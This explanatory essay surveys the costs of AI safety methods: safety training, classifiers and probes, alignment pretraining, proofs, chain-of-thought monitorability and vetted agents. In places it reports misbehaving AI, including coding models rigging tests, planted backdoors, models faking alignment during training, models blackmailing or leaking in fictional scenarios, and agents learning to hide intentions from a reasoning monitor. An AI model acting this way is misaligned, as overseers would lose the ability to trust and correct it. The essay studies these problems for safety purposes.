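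Young's most useful distinction is between overlaps that larger models would avoid and overlaps that they would not. A small model has to fit many features into few dimensions, so unrelated ones end up overlapping by accident. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*d*. A hundred unrelated capabilities would therefore add about 2.5 percentage points to the tax rate in a model with 4,000 dimensions, and half as much in one with 8,000. (If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, this benefit disappears.)

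Other overlaps come from the subject itself. Much of the knowledge a chemist needs is also useful for making a poison, and the skills used in persuasive writing are also used in manipulation. Making the model larger would not separate them. To find out which kind of overlap a task has, Young suggests measuring its tax in models of different sizes from the same family. If the tax keeps shrinking as the models grow, larger models should solve the problem, but if it levels off, the trade-off is inherent in the task.

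Young did not run this test. The paper shows that several earlier results fit the theory, but Young acknowledges that they would also fit many other theories. The mathematics covers only small changes to a model and its average behaviour, so it doesn't show the tax for safety against a determined attacker. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer that chose the wrong direction could calculate a very low tax on something other than safety.

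### Protecting what the model already knows

Developers had practical ways of reducing the tax long before anyone had a theory of it. To repair InstructGPT's losses on translation and question answering, Ouyang and colleagues mixed more of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Some updates made the model's answers more to people's liking, while others trained it to predict ordinary text as before. This recovered much of the lost performance, and people liked the answers just as much. (Other researchers found in 2022 that RLHF could even improve large models.)

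Another early remedy was to average a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from before and after RLHF. If a weight was 2 before RLHF and 4 afterwards, an equal mixture sets it to 3. Lin and colleagues compared several remedies in 2024 and, in Young's account, found that averaging gave the best trade-off between human approval and performance on other tasks. Using different proportions in different layers of the model improved the results further. Averaging also takes very little compute, since the developer already has both sets of weights.

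Both remedies offset some of the damage from safety training after it occurs. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the damage by blocking any change that would affect ordinary tasks.

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a grid of weights, *W*. Suppose *K* holds the inputs that reach the layer when the model works on ordinary tasks. Safety training changes the weights by some amount Δ, so the layer's output on those tasks becomes

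(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* + Δ*K*

If Δ*K* is zero, the output is still *WK*, and the change Δ lies in the null space of *K*.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, with weights of 5 and 2. Ordinary tasks use only the first input, so their input is (1, 0) and the output is 5. Without the projection step, safety training would add 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second, raising the output on ordinary tasks to 8. The projection step removes the 3 and keeps the 4, so the weights become 5 and 6 and ordinary tasks still produce 5. A harmful request with input (0, 1) used to produce 2 and now produces 6, so the model can learn to treat it differently.

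Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through a real model and recorded the inputs to each layer. They calculated the directions in which these inputs had only small components, and at every step of safety training they kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions. The update still improves safety as long as that part is not zero.

Niu and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers on a test called HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the score on a maths test stayed at about 75%. A rival method, W-DOOR, achieved the same HarmBench result but cut the maths score to 37%. Two developers could therefore start with the same model and reach the same result on that safety test, but lose very different amounts of capability. The largest loss from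 Niu and colleagues' method was about 3 points, for Llama3-8B on a test of following instructions.

The development tax was also small. Each training step took 5–8% longer than in reinforcement learning with no protection for capabilities, but was about a fifth faster than in the standard version, which protects capabilities by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The method needed 11,000 safety examples, 40% of the data that the rival methods used.

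When Niu and colleagues used a larger sample of ordinary examples to decide which directions to protect, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because safety training had fewer directions left to use. The mathematical guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample, so an ability that the developer forgot to include could still get worse.

### Choosing what the model learns from

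The training data can matter as much as the training method. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 or 8 points for the other two models. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they may have resembled the way this model already reasoned. But harmful answers also fell only from 51% to 42%, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller GPQA drop came from that resemblance.

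*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several similar methods from other researchers, including collecting better safety examples from an existing reasoning model and, during safety training, freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty and uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check.

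Developers can also start much earlier, in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better if its training data describes well-behaved AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one version, they added invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing, which made up about 1% of the training data.

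They then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered these same kinds of situation, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the 45% rate only to 31%.

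The improvement survived later training in how to be a helpful assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the improved model. The later safety training did not reduce the improved model's misalignment, which rose slightly. Tice and colleagues suggest that this was because the training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while their questions concerned deception and power-seeking. A company could pay for such training and get very little protection against those problems.

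When Tice and colleagues included the documents throughout training, average performance on seven capability tests fell by 4 percentage points. When they added the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, it fell by 2 points. Results varied by test, and the late version lost 6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but gained 1 point in maths. They were able to train each version only once, so they can't say how much of this was chance.

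Adding the documents late also saved a great deal of development work. Training a model from scratch took about 20,000 hours on a top-end chip, and a company could avoid repeating that, and shorten the delay, by adding the documents to a model it already had. After assistant training, the late version chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, against 13% for the version that had read such documents from the beginning. The method needs no new training algorithm, so it fits easily into what companies already do.

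### A safeguard whose cost fell

Developers can also filter a model's conversations without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed, uses it to generate training examples, and trains the classifiers on them. The main drawbacks, extra inference compute and wrongly refused harmless requests, are unusually easy to measure.

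Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an early prototype resisted attacks well but was expensive to run and refused too often. The technical paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes an improved version that built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version still needed 23.7% more compute than the unprotected model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

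Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the next version adds only about 1% to compute use and refuses 0.05% of requests. The company in the earlier example would accept up to 12% extra compute, or about 2% if it expected to lose customers to a rival. It would therefore have turned down the first version but could adopt the second, even in a competitive market.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce the compute that safety classifiers use. To catch more attacks, the researchers first replaced the old pair of classifiers, which examined requests and answers separately, with one that read the whole conversation. This used 50% more compute. They then added a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, which passed on only the roughly 10% of conversations that looked suspicious. This initial classifier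 can raise false alarms fairly often, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it computes internal numbers that it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Since the model has already processed the text, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a typical open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

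Replacing the cheap classifier with a probe cuts the average cost per conversation to about an eighth. Suppose the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per conversation. The cheap classifier costs about a third of a unit and runs on every conversation, while the expensive one runs on 10% of them, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe costs almost nothing and passes 5.5% of conversations to the expensive classifier, so the average falls to 0.055 units.

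| System | Compute, compared with the old design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large, but refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05%). Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of requests on real traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, though still only one request in 2,000.

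The cheaper system does not appear to be weaker than the old one. People paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. These numbers are too small to prove that the new system is stronger. At the old rate, the testers would have found about four weaknesses on average, and there was roughly a one in nine chance of finding one or none. They also worked more than 1,700 hours, which count toward the development tax and are not included in the 1%.

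### How far the savings can go

The largest savings came from targeting. The classifiers came to need much less compute because most conversations never reach the one that uses the most, and Niu and colleagues preserved maths ability by not changing the directions the model uses for maths. Targeting works well when dangerous behaviour is rare and easy to separate from ordinary work, as with requests for help with a nerve agent. Test-rigging by a coding model meets neither condition, because the model does it during ordinary coding and with the same skills it uses to code honestly. A method that protects everything the model does when coding could also protect the cheating.

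Developers can also save money by reusing a model's internal activity or a base model they have already trained. Reuse works best when the safety method suits the developer's existing systems. A company can add a few documents to its training data this month, but it may not be willing to redesign its models for a method that would be equally cheap once installed.

Fixed costs, such as writing a constitution, matter less as budgets grow, but it is unclear whether the performance tax also shrinks as models get larger. Most of the training experiments used models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none measured the tax across a range of model sizes.

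It is also unclear how these costs would change for a system more capable than the people overseeing it. In every experiment, people, or AI models they trusted, could tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic could write rules about weapons because chemists know which information is dangerous, but nobody could write equally clear rules for spotting sabotage in research that no human understands.

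Alignment tests might stop working as models become more capable. Tice and colleagues asked their models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, but a sufficiently capable model could pick the answer its developers wanted without intending to behave that way. They mention the danger that a model might recognise that it is in training and pretend to be aligned to protect its existing goals. Safety training would then seem to have removed the problem with almost no loss of capability, and the measured tax would be close to zero even though the model was no safer.

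Checking whether a model is deceiving its developers would take more than repeating the same tests. A developer might have to study the model's internal activity, have other systems check its work, or keep its reasoning readable, which adds overhead of its own. Anthropic's classifiers guard against people who misuse a model, and they add 1% overhead. Making sure that a much more capable model isn't deceiving its developers could add far more, and so far nobody has a method whose overhead they could measure.

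## Whether safety methods can make AI systems more capable

A safety method would spread most easily if it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it made the model better at its job. Such a method would be the surest kind of alignment windfall, because careless and careful developers both want capability and so would have equal reason to adopt it.

AE Studio, which began as a technology consultancy and now funds its own alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) for seeking out safety methods that also make AI more capable. It thinks the commercial pressure towards more capable AI is too strong to stop, so it prefers methods that raise capability to methods that merely don't reduce it. Competition would then force everyone to use them. In the best case it can imagine, a technique removes the risk of catastrophe and improves capability so much that nobody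 can build competitive advanced AI without it.

In *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), AE Studio compared alignment to solar power. Research, public support and mass production helped bring the cost of solar down from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Georgetown, a traditionally conservative city in Texas, moved to renewable energy in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and steadier costs. AE Studio wants governments to support alignment in a similar way, by offering grants, computing credits or preference in public contracts to companies that use good methods, without penalizing companies that don't.

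A city that buys solar panels to save money also gets clean power, even if it doesn't care about that, because nobody sells a dirtier panel that produces cheaper electricity. The comparison with safety methods may not hold, because an AI developer may be able to use the part of a method that improves the product and leave out the part that makes it safe.

AE Studio also has a stake in the argument. The essay asks for public funding of neglected alignment research, which is the kind AE Studio does. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), published on the company's website, is much the same essay written for conservative readers. It discusses the F-16 fighter instead of solar power and ends by inviting readers to hire the company. This stake is a good reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

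### What the survey asked

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The researchers had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

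Neither question was about the size or direction of the tax. Someone who thinks every safety method makes a model 20% worse could disagree with both statements. AE Studio suspects that respondents weren't worried about the overlap because capabilities research is already moving so fast that alignment research would add little to it. More than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, so most of them did care about faster progress.

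### What RLHF improved

RLHF is AE Studio's main example of a safety method that makes AI systems more capable. Researchers developed it for alignment, and all the major developers now use it, including some that AE Studio thinks hardly care about alignment.

The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. They picked the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers used these choices for RLHF, then tested the trained models on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

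Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models got better at answering questions when the prompt included no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it included some. The larger models also improved at programming, although the feedback contained hardly any code.

These gains were modest. On the programming test, putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. The effect of size may also be partly an artifact of the data, because nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so suited the large models best. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), found a similar pattern using only a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one of its tests, however, models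 of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt.

One reader of AE Studio's post objected that the gains come from training a model to be helpful, while training it to be harmless still reduces its capability. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, capability would probably rise further. AE Studio replied that refusals matter little compared with the enormous difference between GPT-4 and its raw version, much of which it credits to RLHF.

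Bai and colleagues' results support the objection. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at picking the helpful answer. Whenever users expressed any displeasure, some of the early assistants told them to seek therapy or professional help. The conflict between the two goals was milder in large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and 1.5% in the largest.

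The two sides compare the safe model with different baselines. Suppose customers value a raw model at 50, a model trained only to be helpful at 90, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless at 87. The safe model is worth 37 more than the raw one. But a company that didn't care about safety would train its model to be helpful rather than sell the raw one, so the safe model's tax is the difference between 90 and 87, or 3.

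AE Studio is still right that doing what users ask is part of alignment, and that RLHF made models much better at it. That improvement pays for itself because customers notice it at once, but they have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help somebody else build a weapon.

### Whether the tax disappears as models grow

The 2022 pattern did not hold for every safety method, so building larger models did not by itself eliminate the tax. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' experiments were well above the old threshold, but the main one still lost 7 to 31 points.

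Later research gives more weight to how developers train a model than to its size. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which used questions about culture in 16 countries, models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Across 17 models, the gap between these rates had almost no relation to size (a correlation of 0.17, which could easily be chance), but in two model families each further stage of training widened it. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models of different sizes within the same family, reports that very small models may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour. Among models with the same basic design, different training produced very different balances of safety and usefulness.

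Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, still had to rely on the 2021 and 2022 results for how lost capability varies with size. Canale's own experiments measured a different part of the tax, the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed standard of safety. For a model of size *N*, the effort is

*B* = *a* × *N*ᵅ

where *a* sets the starting level and α determines how fast the effort grows. If α is 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort, so safety takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows with the model. If α is 1.5, it needs about 32 times the effort, and the share more than triples.

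The early results are fairly encouraging. α was 0.60 for protecting text classifiers against attack. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, it was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. It was about 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but that estimate was too uncertain to show whether α was above or below 1.

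Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. When the trigger was known, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. Safety training that didn't use the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five model sizes. The effort figures therefore apply to faults that developers know how to look for.

Measurements on small models can also mislead researchers about large ones. For example, one fault in a model of size *N* might need 100 × *N*⁰·⁵ units of effort and another *N*¹·⁵. At size 1 the total is 101, nearly all from the first fault, so a researcher would measure an α of about 0.5 and conclude that growth makes safety easier. At size 100 each fault needs 1,000 units. At size 10,000 the first needs 10,000 units and the second needs a million, so α is close to 1.5. Canale proves that whenever the total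 is a sum of this kind, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the effort grows at larger sizes.

### Methods that developers can use for either purpose

Another of AE Studio's examples is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through two mistakes that cancel out. If the developer rewards only the final answer, training reinforces the mistakes too. Rewarding sound steps should make the model better at maths and its reasoning easier for people to check.

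In 2024 AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that safety methods can make AI systems more capable. The model had scored four times better on a difficult test of resistance to misuse. A reader pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed in its public documents whether it had trained o1 with the method in question, so nobody could credit the method with the improvement. The 2025 essay added Step-KTO, a method that marks each reasoning step right or wrong and improved scores on hard maths tests. That supports the claim about capability, but maths scores don't measure whether the model became safer.

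AE Studio is most excited about prosocial designs, which would give AI systems something like the mechanisms that let people feel empathy and understand one another. A system with these mechanisms would consider other people's interests by default. AE Studio suspects that many social skills depend on them too. If so, they would make a system more capable as well as kinder. A critic answered that an agent with one goal will always pursue it better than an agent that must also serve another. AE Studio replied that designers could make other people's interests part of the agent's own goal. This would remove the conflict inside the agent, but a rival could still build an agent without those interests, and AE Studio has no measurements showing that such an agent would be less capable.

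The 2025 essay lists ten papers as recent examples of alignment giving a competitive advantage. The essay's summaries mention harmlessness among the results of only two. Four are about better answers to maths, common-sense or planning problems. Another, Lin and colleagues' work on averaging a model's weights, reduced the capability loss from RLHF but did not turn it into a gain. The list shows that ideas popular with alignment researchers often improve models, but it contains much less evidence that they improve safety at the same time.

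The reader who thought harmlessness training still had a positive tax also argued that a technique shouldn't count as having a negative tax if developers can use it for either safety or capability. For example, an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it becomes more capable even if it considers only whether its plan will work. Also considering whether the plan is ethical takes slightly longer, and that extra time is a small positive tax.

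AE Studio agreed about techniques of that sort, but distinguished them from techniques that inherently improve both capability and alignment. It gave RLHF as the best example of the second kind. RLHF is a poor example, because Bai and colleagues trained some models for helpfulness alone, and those were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. To work as solar power did, a safety method would have to be inseparable from the capability it brings. AE Studio thinks researchers could find many such methods, but it has not yet identified a clear case.

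### Making both safe and dangerous systems easier to build

Even if alignment research improves capability on average, dangerous AI may remain easier to build than safe AI. For example, a dangerous system might cost 100 to build and a safe one 150. If alignment researchers then invent tools that cut these costs to 70 and 110, AI becomes more capable for the money. But a developer still saves 40 by building the dangerous system, and can now afford to build it sooner.

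A reader raised this objection, and AE Studio accepted the distinction. It replied that it wants techniques so good that a developer seeking the most capable system would choose them over other ways of getting the same capability, and that it was not celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. In the example, the tools would have to bring the safe system's cost below 70. That would solve the problem, but in its reply AE Studio describes what such a technique would achieve without giving a reason to expect one.

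### Safetywashing

A method can also appear to improve safety when it has only improved capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as passing off capability gains as progress on safety, and examines how easily common safety tests allow it.

They gathered dozens of language models' scores on twelve capability tests and put the scores on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests that varied most across the models and used it as a capability score. For chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings were identical, and −100% means one was the reverse of the other.

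| Safety test | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to misuse it | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
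| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the first three safety tests in the table correlated with capability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability in around half of the safety tests they examined. A company could raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model.

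AE Studio claims a negative tax, meaning that applying a safety method makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues' result isn't evidence for this, because they compared finished models that differed in many ways. It mostly means that models gain some desirable properties as they become more capable, so developers don't need a special safety method to get them. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve.

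The negative correlations don't prove that fixing those problems is expensive either. More capable models have more knowledge of biology, and therefore of biological weapons. Removing that knowledge may well reduce some legitimate abilities. But a less sycophantic model could be more useful, and Canale's review mentions a cheap remedy for sycophancy that uses invented training examples.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used score on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model, so a company could announce that its model is less biased when the model has mainly become better at reasoning.

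Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Models' accuracy across safe and unsafe records correlated with their general knowledge at 0.71, but their ability to recognise the safe records correlated with it at only 0.16. Under the test's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. So even on a single test, whether safety seems to correlate with capability can depend on which score is used.

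Wang and colleagues also gave models fictional situations in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early signs of a similar pattern in several other tests. Targeted training can evidently prevent such behaviour, since Anthropic nearly eliminated it in its own models. But developers can't rely on models to behave better as they become more capable.

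### Which claims the evidence supports

"Negative tax" can refer to three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that some safety methods improve a model enough to make up for their drawbacks. RLHF is good evidence for this if safety includes following instructions properly, and its spread through the industry shows how quickly competing companies can adopt a method that customers like. The evidence suggests that the part of RLHF that prevents harm to other people makes models less capable, though perhaps only slightly in large models.

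The evidence doesn't support the much stronger claim that *most* safety methods add at least as much capability as they take away. AE Studio chose its examples to fit its argument, so they can't show what is typical. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that remedies for the capability loss from safety methods work but still leave a slight loss. When Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI to a model's training data, much as one supporter of AE Studio's argument had proposed, average capability fell by 2 to 4 points.

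Some safety methods seem to cause no loss of capability. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports safety training that left a model's internal activity on 300 ordinary prompts almost unchanged. Techniques like this work by leaving ordinary behaviour alone, so they are unlikely to improve it. Ulurmak and Kurban's survey supports no general rule, optimistic or pessimistic, about how safety methods affect usefulness, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together in each case.

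The choice of strategy depends most on whether safety methods sufficient for very capable systems will pay for themselves. Nobody has such a method, and AE Studio does not claim to have one, so nobody has measured its cost. A footnote to the clean-energy essay calls methods like its ten examples "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems" and adds that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight.

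A safe system will probably need several methods, and a developer acting voluntarily can choose among them. If one method earns the developer 5 and another costs 30, adopting both costs 25. The developer will adopt only the first, because it can keep that profit without paying for the second. Profitable methods can make AI safer in ways that customers notice, but the required tax also includes the cost of methods that protect everyone else.

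## Expensive safety methods and what it takes to have them ready

Researchers who think that profitable safety methods will not be enough have several expensive ones in mind. A developer could prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits, keep the system's written reasoning readable, reserve expensive agents for the most dangerous tasks, or stop making its models more capable until safety research catches up. These methods differ widely in cost and in how close they are to being usable.

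### Mathematical guarantees

Testing can find faults in a system, but it can't show that none are left, because nobody can try every situation. A proof can cover every possible situation at once. "Guaranteed safe AI" refers to approaches that would require such a proof before an AI system does anything important. Since mid-2024, a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has funded this kind of work through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

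In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, writes that a guarantee requires engineers to write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a specification of which behaviour is acceptable. They also need a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification.

Suppose an AI controls a power grid whose frequency should stay within half a hertz of 50 hertz. Let *x* be the distance from 50 hertz, and suppose that in the engineers' model the controller halves *x* every second. Now take the quantity

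*V* = *x*²

After one second, *x* becomes *x*/2, so *V* falls to a quarter of its previous value. Since *V* never rises, *x* can't grow either, and a grid that starts within the limit stays within it. This one line of algebra covers every possible starting point. Mathematicians call a function like *V* a Lyapunov function, and here it serves as the certificate.

Real grids have too many variables for anyone to write *V* by hand, particularly when the controller is a neural network. But a computer can train a second network to serve as *V*, and checking a proposed certificate takes much less work than finding one. The engineers therefore have to trust their model of the grid and the small program that checks the certificate, but not the AI that found it. The proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as the way power lines sag in hot weather.

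The developer's main expense is skilled labour, because people have to write the model and the specification and revise both when the real system changes. Searching for certificates also takes compute. The AI also performs less well, because it may take only actions that the engineers can prove safe, and sometimes they won't be able to prove that a better action is safe.

The known costs are research budgets. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. Its *Safeguarded AI* page also describes £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. A company could not use these figures to work out what it would pay to guarantee its own product.

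The method has worked best on fairly small pieces of software. An American military research programme called HACMS put proved components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, where they withstood attacks by teams of experts. Proofs about the behaviour of a general-purpose AI system are much further off, and Safeguarded AI has changed its aims accordingly. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies the AI's work before anyone uses it. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, has in effect stopped counting on the agreement that would have brought its expensive method into general use, and now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

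### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A person or another AI model can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but this helps only while the text reflects what the model is actually doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues discussed the "monitorability tax", which is what developers give up to keep the chain of thought accurate. They expected developers of the most advanced models to accept this tax by deploying slightly less capable models or spending more on inference.

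The tax is the savings and improvements that the developer gives up. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, but it leaves less for a monitor to read. A model designed to do more computation for each word it writes also leaves the monitor less to read. The developer may also have to give up some training. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded coding agents for reasoning that a monitor approved of, the agents at first became more capable without cheating more. Further training taught them to hide their intentions, so a developer that wants to keep a useful monitor has to skip such training or stop it early.

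One of the drawbacks is easy to avoid. A company that shows users a model's raw reasoning has to train the model to keep forbidden material out of it, which could also teach the model to conceal things. The company can instead have another model write a summary for users, and not train the first model to filter its reasoning.

The clearest figures come from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They took GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, and trained it to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning. To measure the damage they used two qualities that Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had defined. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. An AI judge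 scored each from 0 to 4, and Anwar and colleagues combined them as

monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

Reasoning that scores 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility gets 2, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5, because complete reasoning isn't much use to a reader who can't understand it.

On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 after 200 steps of training for brevity. Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the model. They had it write several chains of thought for each question, each followed by an answer, and rewarded a chain when its own answer was more likely after it than after the other chains. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, well below 0.8, so the chain contains a good deal of information about the answer and is rewarded. If the probability is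 the same after all four, the chain contains no information specific to the answer and gets no reward. They also penalized the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, since it could otherwise have invented a private code.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
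| AIME (mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The repair worked best on the science test, whose questions most resembled the training questions. If, for example, brevity training had cut the typical chain from 1,000 reasoning tokens to 600, keeping 80.2% of that saving would mean using about 680. The repaired model would then need 13% more tokens than the brief one, while going back to the original would take 67% more. Accuracy on the mathematics and general tests stayed the same or improved, so the repair would require extra inference and training compute but would not reduce capability.

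These numbers come from a single model and cover only ordinary conditions. They don't show what it would take to keep a model readable if it had an incentive to hide its reasoning. Keeping models readable may also require larger sacrifices as they improve. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training models to reason can make their reasoning more monitorable without any special effort, but that allowing longer texts during training may reduce this gain even when it improves performance. A developer would then have to choose between a more capable model and a more readable one.

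### Vetted agents for critical tasks

Most of what AI agents do could not cause a catastrophe, however badly it went. A company could let ordinary agents fix small bugs and draft advertisements, and reserve much more expensive ones for tasks such as training and deploying its next model. The expensive agents might be models that the company chose because their workings are easier to inspect, or that it had spent months vetting. They might also use far more inference compute on each task. Businesses already handle payments this way, letting a few trusted employees pay from the company's bank account while everyone else sends them requests. A government could formalize this by requiring that only approved agents do certain work.

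This arrangement concentrates the tax on the tasks where paying it does the most good. Leike's formula for the tax on a model that needs several answers on some tasks, *p* × (*n* − 1), also applies here. If an agent costs 100 times as much (*n*) and does 0.1% of the work (*p*), the tax is 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. Using the agent for everything would raise the tax to 9,900%.

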